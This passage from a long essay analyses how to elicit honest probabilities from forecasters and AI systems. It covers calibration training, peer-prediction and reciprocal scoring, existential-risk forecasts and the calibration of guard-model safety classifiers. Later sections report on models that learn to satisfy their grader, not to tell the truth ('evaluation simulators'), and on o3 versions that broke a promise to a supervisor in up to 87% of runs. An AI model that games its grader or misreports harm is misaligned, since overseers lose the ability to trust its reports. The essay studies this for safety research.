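Bereket and Leskovec tested this on real gene-alteration experiments in cells, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast whether altering a given gene would have a strong effect. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division, and 0.04 or less without it or with either of two other algorithms. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

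### Belief or fit?

Bereket and Leskovec also ran a simpler experiment, which shows that a model can be well calibrated without believing anything. Their model was a table with one row for each of 20 categories of question, and each row held adjustable weights for 99 possible forecasts. Trained with the log score and without the division, the table reached a calibration error of 0.002, because training had adjusted each row until its forecast matched the frequency of the event.

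By our definition, a report is honest only if it matches a belief. But training may simply teach a language model to attach a number to features of questions that tended to go with right answers. Damani and colleagues point out that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, so any probability between 0 and 1 must reflect the limits of what the model can work out. We could define the model's belief as the best estimate it could make from the information inside it. We would then need to know whether such an estimate exists before training and whether the stated number follows it.

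Some evidence suggests that a model can hold information that its stated confidence leaves out. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the internal activity of the model they had trained only for correctness on mathematics. Given a right and a wrong answer, the formula rated the right one higher 65% of the time, while the model's stated confidence did so 47% of the time. The RLCR model's stated confidence did so 67% of the time. This fits the idea that RLCR training brings existing information into the stated number. But the formula was fitted using answers already marked right or wrong, and the RLCR model is a different model, so the comparison does not show that either model had formed a belief.

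Beliefs should also be consistent with each other. When the RLCR model repeatedly analysed the same answer, its stated confidence usually varied little. Damani and colleagues collected different answers to the same question and added up the confidences. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar tasks they were often above 1. When the total is above 1, a theorem by Predd and colleagues implies that some other set of confidences would have a better total Brier score whichever answer was right.

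Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, a separate format reward requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. That makes the output more useful to a doctor comparing possible diagnoses, but because the developers trained for this consistency directly, it is weak evidence of what the model believes.

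A better test is whether the stated confidence is still reliable in situations the training did not cover. In one such test, models that ConfTuner had trained on percentages also gave more informative answers than the other methods when asked to state their confidence as high, medium or low. However, the high calibration errors on unfamiliar questions suggest that the stated number depends partly on the success rates in the training data.

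A well-calibrated confidence gives the chance that the grader will mark an answer correct, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. In the HotpotQA experiments, an answer had to match the reference text exactly, so a correct answer in different words was marked wrong. The model learned to estimate its chance of passing that check. A model that learns to produce answers that its grader accepts could state that chance accurately even when the answers are false.

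## How can a forecast be scored when the outcome may never be seen or paid for?

A client who can't wait for the outcome can score a forecast against other people's reports instead. Such schemes can reward careful work, and under some assumptions a forecaster does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. But forecasters can also do well by all giving the same uninformative answer.

In the training described in the last section, a grader could mark every answer immediately. But a forecaster who gives the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 may wait decades for her score, and if the catastrophe happens, she may not be alive to receive it.

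### When a payment is worth more in one outcome

Suppose a client pays by a strictly proper rule S, and a forecaster with belief p values each dollar w times as much if the event happens as if it does not. She chooses the report q that maximises

wp · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

Dividing this by wp + 1 − p doesn't change the best report, but it turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the expected score of someone whose belief is wp/(wp + 1 − p). Because the rule is strictly proper, her best report is exactly that:

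q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

She reports odds that are w times the odds she believes. The distortion is the same under every strictly proper rule, and larger payments don't reduce it.

| Value of w | Example | Report if belief is 0.1 | Report if belief is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody is left to collect | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | She expects to collect after half of such catastrophes | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 1 | Payment is worth the same either way | 0.1 | 0.01 |
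| 1.63 | She is paid now if it happens, in ten years if not | 0.153 | 0.016 |

The last row assumes that she discounts future money at 5% a year, which gives a factor of about 1.63 over ten years (1.05¹⁰). If a catastrophe might come early and might also kill her, those two possibilities move w in opposite directions, so the client may not know whether her report is too high or too low.

If the client knows w and w is above zero, they can divide the reported odds by w. If w is zero, every forecaster reports 0 whatever she believes, and no finite payment changes that. Paying with chances to win a prize has the same problem.

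### Impatient forecasters

Hoga and Lehmann (2026) study early payment in *Time preference effects in forecasting* and found no earlier study of it. In their example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match against Bob, and a forecaster gives the probability that she will win the match. If the players are evenly matched, this probability is 0.75. Two-thirds of Alice's wins come in the second game, which ends the match early, while Bob can win only in the third. If an early payment is worth 10% more to the forecaster, w averages 1.067 and the forecaster reports 0.762. If asked for Bob's probability of winning, the forecaster would report 0.238 despite believing it is 0.25.

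Impatience also distorts forecasts of when something will happen. Suppose an event is certain to occur within 20 years, is equally likely at any moment in that period, and triggers the client's payment as soon as it occurs. Hoga and Lehmann use a score that adds up the Brier loss for every date. Under their formula, a forecaster who discounts at 5% a year reports a 62% chance that the event will occur in the first ten years, although she believes the chance is 50%.

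They looked for the effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 about events that could happen early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly. The 202 forecasters were close to calibrated on the fixed-date questions, but their probabilities were too high for events that could happen early. After adjusting for topic, they estimate from a model that an average forecaster gives 32.9% to a fixed-date event with a 30% chance, and 36.4% to an equally likely event that could happen early. For events with a 70% chance, the figures are about 70% and 79%.

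Impatience is probably not the whole explanation. To account for the gap at 30% by itself, it would have to make an early payment worth about 17% more than a late one, and for the gap at 70%, about 59% more. The median forecast horizon was 118 days, so even the smaller figure implies a discount rate of about 60% a year. Forecasters may overestimate how fast the world changes. Hoga and Lehmann concede that a cognitive bias could produce the same gaps, but they think it unlikely, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Overestimating change would produce that pattern too.

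Hoga and Lehmann see drawbacks in every remedy. Raising later payments to offset discounting requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate, and correcting the reports afterwards requires knowing exactly how people distort them. Paying nothing removes the reason to be careful. They prefer to ask about a fixed date and pay nobody before then. That works for elections and recessions, though someone whose public warning comes true early still gains a reputation immediately. It doesn't help with events that would leave nobody to pay.

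### Scoring one report against another

The client therefore needs to score the forecast against something that will appear soon and is statistically related to what the forecaster knows. Another person's report may serve this purpose, a method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) call peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They had product reviews in mind, but their numbers also fit two engineers who separately inspect the same dam.

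Suppose the dam is equally likely to be sound or weak. An inspection shows a good sign with probability 0.85 if it is sound and 0.45 if it is weak. An engineer who sees a good sign should give the other a 71% chance of seeing one too. After a bad sign, that chance is 54%. The client, who knows these figures, then does three things:

1. turns the first engineer's report into a probability that the second will report a good sign, which is 0.71 or 0.54;
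2. collects the second engineer's report;
3. pays the first engineer the logarithmic score of that probability, treating the second report as the outcome.

If the second engineer reports honestly, the first maximizes her expected score by doing the same. After a bad sign, her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or −0.69, if she reports it, and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29, or −0.75, if she claims to have seen a good one. Paying the engineers to agree would give her a reason to lie after a bad sign, because the other engineer is still more likely to report a good one. From one honest report of a bad sign, the client can calculate a 0.79 probability that the dam is weak, without waiting for it to fail.

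However, it is also an equilibrium for both engineers to report a good sign whatever they see. Each then receives ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than the −0.63 that honest engineers average, but the client learns nothing from their reports. Neither engineer gains by changing her report alone, since reporting a bad sign would lower her score to ln 0.54, or −0.62. The client must also know how often sound and weak dams produce each sign, and nobody has such figures for an unprecedented catastrophe.

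### Surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scheme that doesn't require the client to know these probabilities, although the respondents must still agree on them. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how the others will answer. If a share x of the group gives an answer, and the geometric mean of the group's predictions for it is g, everyone who chose that answer scores

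ln(x/g).

An answer scores well when it is more common than the group predicted. A second term uses a logarithmic score to reward accurate predictions of how common each answer will be. The client chooses this term's weight, α.

Suppose many engineers inspect the dam, and it is weak, so 55% of them see a bad sign. The engineers who see one predict that 46% of the group will report a bad sign, and the rest predict 29%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is 37.5%, so reporting "bad" scores ln(0.55/0.375), or 0.38, and reporting "good" scores −0.30. If the dam is sound, "bad" scores −0.73 and "good" scores 0.22. An engineer who saw a bad sign thinks the dam is weak with probability 0.79, so her expected score is 0.15 if she reports the sign and −0.19 if she hides it. She does best to report it, even though she expects most of the group to report "good".

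The scheme works because people who see a bad sign take it as evidence that others have seen one, while people who don't see one underestimate how many others have. The scheme also has equilibria in which people don't answer honestly. If every engineer ignores the dam, answers by coin toss and predicts an even split, both answers score ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and nobody gains by changing. Honest engineers in this example average 0.08 for their answers and lose α times that for their predictions, so they score higher than the coin-tossers if α is below 1.

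### Predicting the median of a skilled group

Both schemes need a short list of possible reports, but *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) lets forecasters state any number. The client recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close her report q is to the other team's median m, with a loss of (q − m)².

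Her best report is the value she expects m to have, by the same algebra as for the Brier score. This equals her belief only if she expects the other team to agree with her on average. If she believes the probability is 10% but expects a median of 4%, her best report is 4%.

Karger and colleagues give a model in which honesty is still optimal. Each forecaster cares at least a little about the truth, and her research gives her an unbiased estimate of it, which is also her best guess at the others' average. But in the model, forecasters start with no information in common. Suppose instead that they have all read a published estimate of 2%, and one forecaster's research points to 10%. If the two sources deserve equal weight, her belief is 6%. She expects the others to rely on the published figure, so she shifts her report towards it, and they reason the same way. If four-fifths of her payoff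 depends on matching the others' average and one-fifth on being right, her equilibrium report is about 3.3%. If only matching counts, she reports 2% and ignores her research. Karger and colleagues cite a related 2014 result by Waggoner and Chen, that paying two people to agree elicits what is common knowledge between them.

Large teams that share what they find should reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read the article can let it affect her report.

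False equilibria remain possible. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each would arrive at 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, and 0 after no work at all. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. The scheme therefore depends on the forecasters' reputation for diligence, so Karger and colleagues want people with strong records.

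### How reciprocal scoring did in tests

In a randomised test, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, a standardised squared error where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the controls.

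On a second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, −0.51 against −0.61. This result deserves little weight because the measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five stated percentiles, which rewards forecasters for giving the same number for all five instead of honestly reporting their uncertainty.

In the test, people forecast about as accurately when they tried to match a good panel's forecasts as when they tried to predict the outcome itself. However, the panel members were competing for accuracy on questions with known answers, and a panel forecasting extinction would have no such answer to be scored against.

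In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two independent teams of skilled forecasters to estimate American Covid-19 deaths under 13 policies, most of which would never be tried. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but their agreement didn't mean their forecasts were accurate. Their combined median forecast for 2020 with no sudden change of policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September.

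### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring for catastrophes was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, forecasters answering questions about dates after 2030 gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and the reciprocal score depended on those predictions.

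This design removes the incentive to shift one's own forecast towards the consensus, because a forecaster can predict 4% for the others and still give 10% as her own view. But it also means nobody paid her to report her own view honestly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of intermediate steps towards extinction.

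The table gives median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe means AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
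| Superforecasters, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.24% |

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk for every source of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This is a weak reason to trust their estimates more, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known; the two groups predicted the experts equally well.

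A forecaster with an unusual opinion can also get a poor reciprocal score by assuming that others share it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That error is weak evidence about AI risk itself.

### How the near-term forecasts have fared

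By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to what actually happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
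| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are hardly independent tests, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have got them all wrong. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

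The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use accuracy to choose between 2% and 12%. The results so far do count against the assumptions about timing behind the lower figures. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Without that condition, their median for extinction from AI had been 0.225%. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, participants who now expect advanced AI sooner should raise their estimates. Another test will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

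### Were the forecasts honest?

Most of the evidence above concerns whether forecasts were accurate, not whether forecasters reported what they believed. The superforecasters may have sincerely thought an Olympiad gold medal very unlikely, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise.

The most direct evidence on honesty comes from the Covid-19 study, where the bonus depended on matching the other team. In a later anonymous survey, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. These answers suggest that many skilled forecasters stay honest even when the payment gives them a reason to misreport, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and people may be reluctant to admit misreporting.

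In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters did not change each other's forecasts much in four months, despite rewards for persuasion. If participants had been adjusting their forecasts to match the group, the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2% should have moved closer. Their continued disagreement suggests that they were stating their own views, although some may have been defending a position they had already taken in front of their team.

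With probabilities this small, people may not have a definite belief to report. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and a reader of its announcement pointed out that their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and guessed that it would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had answered in percentages.

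## Can a classifier's probability of harm be trusted?

A classifier's probability of harm can be far from the true probability, because it depends on annotators' labels and on the mix of examples in the training data. Developers can correct some of this error with simple arithmetic. Annotators' systematic mistakes are harder to correct, and they matter more with capable AI predictors, which could learn to predict the mistakes.

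AI companies use such classifiers, called guard models, to screen what people ask a language model and what it replies. Similar classifiers could screen the actions an AI agent is about to take.

### What the log score elicits

A simple classifier has no goals, so it has nothing to gain from a false report. Training adjusts its outputs to improve their average log score. Among inputs that the classifier can't tell apart, let s be the share that annotators labelled harmful. The log score is strictly proper, so the average score on these inputs is highest when the classifier gives each one the probability s. With enough data, its output therefore approaches the probability that annotators would label an input harmful, which may differ from the probability that the input is harmful.

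Suppose annotators catch 80% of harmful inputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the true probability of harm is p, the probability of a "harmful" label is

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p.

A true probability of 1% becomes 5.75%, and certain harm becomes 80%. A developer who knows the error rates can recover p by subtracting 0.05 from the output and dividing by 0.75. When harm is unlikely, though, this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If annotators flag 4% of harmless inputs instead of 5%, an output of 5.75% means a 2.3% probability of harm instead of 1%.

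The correction also assumes that annotators make mistakes equally often on all kinds of input. Suppose they wrongly flag 40% of harmless questions that sound violent, and catch only 20% of harmful requests that sound innocent. Even if the classifier can recognise both kinds perfectly, it will give the harmless questions 0.4 and the harmful requests 0.2. No single formula applied to the outputs can correct this order without misplacing other inputs.

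### Rare harm

Harmful inputs are rare in ordinary use, so developers often add enough of them to make up half of the training data. An output of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is harmful. Because the training data was evenly split, those odds mean that inputs like this one are nine times as common among the harmful examples as among the harmless ones. If only 1 input in 1,000 is harmful in use, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

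| Output after training on half harmful data | Real probability if 1 in 100 is harmful | Real probability if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

These corrected figures are hard to check against ordinary traffic, because most of the "harmful" labels there will be wrong. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are harmful, the annotators who miss 20% of harmful inputs and mislabel 5% of harmless ones would flag 80 inputs correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

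The correction in the table also requires that harmful and harmless inputs each look the same in use as they did in training. This can fail when people adapt to the classifier. People may reword blocked requests, so harmful inputs gradually look more like harmless ones. The features that used to indicate harm then become weaker evidence, and the developer needs new labelled examples to measure how much weaker.

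### Blocked actions

Annotators can still read a text that a guard model blocks and judge whether it was harmful, but nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. The approval rules discussed earlier have the same problem.

Training only on the actions that went ahead can make a dangerous kind of action look safe. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 actions of some kind would cause harm, and human reviewers stop 80 of those and nothing else. Of the 920 actions that go ahead, 20 cause harm, so a classifier trained on the outcomes gives this kind of action a 2.2% probability of harm. That figure is correct as long as the reviewers are there. If the company removes them because the figure is low, the rate of harm rises to 10%.

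One remedy is to let a random 1% of blocked actions go ahead and count each one 100 times, the same weighting a client can use when choosing between projects at random. This might be acceptable for suspicious refund requests, but not for actions that could be catastrophic. For those, developers have to rely on simulations or expert judgment, and the experts may make systematic mistakes too.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

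Measured calibration is often poor, even on test data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models were small open models, well behind the best of 2026. Each had to choose between flagging an item and not flagging it, and Hu recorded the probability it gave each option.

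The calibration error in the table applies to each model's confidence in the answer it chose.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.73 |
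| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 1.42 |

All six models had a log loss above 0.69 (ln 2), so they did worse than a forecaster who ignored the items and reported 0.5 for each. Most of them usually chose the right answer, but they were so confident when wrong that their errors greatly increased their log loss. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items despite having almost the lowest calibration error, which again shows that calibration is a poor guide to usefulness.

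Hu reduced the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every output by the same number. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With these divisors, an output of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. On items that Hu had not used to choose the divisor, calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the method never moves an output across 0.5, so Llama still flags 85% of harmless items.

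It also doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, and that ranking is what matters if humans review the doubtful cases. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's error rate on the rest was still 24.7%.

The outputs also depended on the form of the question. Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag" for four models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 cases, the model switched from mostly making one kind of error to mostly making the other. This makes the outputs hard to interpret as stable estimates of harm.

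The four dedicated guard models had an average calibration error of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not clearly overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed many harmful items (34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma). ShieldGemma's output is the probability of a label under its own policy, which covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses may be correct under that policy.

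Earlier evidence supports this. Hu cites a 2025 audit in which Hongfu Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident.

A different training method may help. Most guard models predict the label from the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, LLaDA-Guard, that was instead trained to estimate how likely the text would be if it were safe and how likely if it were unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two log probabilities, which equals the log odds of harm if harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

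On benchmarks that were not in its training data, LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest alternatives. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. LLaDA-Guard also correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", compared with 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard model.

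Lek and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples, and assumed that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when converting its scores to probabilities. They point out that the real frequency is often unknown. If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, a user has to subtract 6.9 from the score before converting it. Neither their calibration figures nor Hu's show how accurate the corrected probabilities would be.

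Which model is best also depends on how rare harm is. Hu calculates each model's expected loss from false alarms and misses, and OLMo has the lowest of the six general-purpose models when harm is rare. At 1 harmful item in 1,000, this holds until a miss is counted as about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison keeps every model's threshold at one half, but a developer with reliable probabilities could lower the threshold of a better model instead. Some of the harmless test items were deliberately tricky, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary use.

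### Would a more capable predictor report what it knows?

A capable AI system may notice signs of harm that no annotator could. Researchers call getting it to report them honestly "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method can guarantee honesty if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and doesn't distinguish between equally successful systems.

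In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI system learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly, but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A policy that judges whether the code is correct and a policy that predicts whether the engineer would call it correct both get a perfect score in training, because they disagree only about the harder code, which is not in the training data. Training may therefore produce a system that follows the second policy, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

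If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

Random labeling errors do less damage. Friedl and colleagues study systems that give a single answer instead of a probability, and call an answer honest if the system considers it the most likely one. If p is the system's probability that an item is harmful, and annotators mislabel a random 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, the probability of a "harmful" label is 0.1 + 0.8p. This is above one half exactly when p is, so a system that predicts the more likely label will still give its honest answer.

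With the earlier error rates of 20% for harmful inputs and 5% for harmless ones, "harmful" is the more likely label only when p is above 0.6. The system therefore has a reason to answer dishonestly only when p is between 0.5 and 0.6, where it is nearly undecided. Systematic errors can make it dishonest even when it is nearly certain. If it is 99% sure that an innocent-sounding request is harmful, but has learned that annotators catch only 20% of such requests, it maximises its expected reward by answering "harmless".

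The proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to achieve, so they do little to weaken the result. The assumption that training doesn't distinguish between equally successful systems is more questionable. Real training methods may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't establish whether honesty or simulation is simpler, or how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. Developers who could read a system's beliefs from its internal workings might be able to reward honesty directly, and Friedl and colleagues suggest more research on this.

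Training a model to state probabilities under a proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because the rule still scores its reports against the evaluator's verdict, as it did for the models trained with RLCR. Friedl and colleagues also note that a proper rule rewards a forecaster for each report, whereas developers want a system to remain honest after training, when nobody is scoring it.

### Do trained models side with the grader?

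There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader. This is normally hard to detect because the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished following the grader from following the developers by changing what a model believes about each.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy does what its documents said the grader rewards, the model favours the grader over the leadership. When they tried the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually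 identified that party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

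| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is more revealing, because the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the opposite.

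Højmark and colleagues also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preferred style more strongly, although the trend was weak or mixed in some tests. Their preferences between other parties changed much less.

These experiments suggest that evaluation simulators are a practical concern, since a model that learns to do what its grader rewards could also learn to report the probability of harm its grader would accept. But the experiments measured actions, not probabilities, and the models had no safety training, so the results don't show that any guard model misstates the risk of harm.

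### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose avoiding this danger by never rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Developers could then use the predictor to block another AI system's actions when the predicted probability of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a predictor and prove some results about it, but have not built one.

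The first step is to separate claims from facts in the training data. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The truth of the claim is a separate, unobserved variable. This separation is meant to let the predictor learn what people say without learning to imitate them.

Training then moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause. It can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. But its answers can't change the data it learns from, so unlike the performative forecasters, it doesn't gain by making the world more predictable.

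In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and if the predictor announces a probability of "right" between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the counter to a target of 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. All its forecasts would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't rule this out. Their condition requires the training to treat this predictor exactly like its mirror image, which steers towards −10, so the training can't favor one target over the other. It could still favor a predictor that steers towards 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image.

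To use the predictor as a guard, its developers specify a harmful event. Before an answer is released, the predictor estimates the log odds of that event with and without the release. The guard withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by at least a set limit. For example, with a limit of 0.7, it would withhold any answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, since the log odds would rise by 1.1.

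Small increases can still add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log odds by 0.05 would all pass, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a real system also needs a limit on the total risk.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still cause too much harm behind the guard. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. The probability is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous before training, and training increases that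 share by a factor of at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this without proving it. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate the danger on many separate occasions. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guard misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, only one in 10^20,000 would make all of them. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

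The figure of 10^20,000 is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But in a real neural network, a single misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise one kind of manipulation, R could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for rarity would weaken if dangerous errors lay in directions that hardly affect the training loss. In practice, no one can calculate R or C. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

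The argument also depends on the ideal posterior being safe behind the guard, which may not be true if the data contain too little information about a danger. It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, and that nobody has chosen the data to bring about harm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several such predictors. It also leaves open which harmful event developers should specify.

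Repeated training creates a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observations from one predictor's use to the training data for a later one. If the first predictor was used to decide which actions to block, the new data would not include the results of the blocked actions. A company might also keep the design whose predictors had led to the results it liked best. That would reward predictors for their consequences across generations, even if no single training run did.

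The most basic objection comes from the impossibility result, which Friedl and colleagues say also applies to systems that are not agents. They give an earlier version of this proposal as an example, and Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers. The training data are mostly claims, so a predictor might learn to take "this is true" to mean "a well-informed person would say this".

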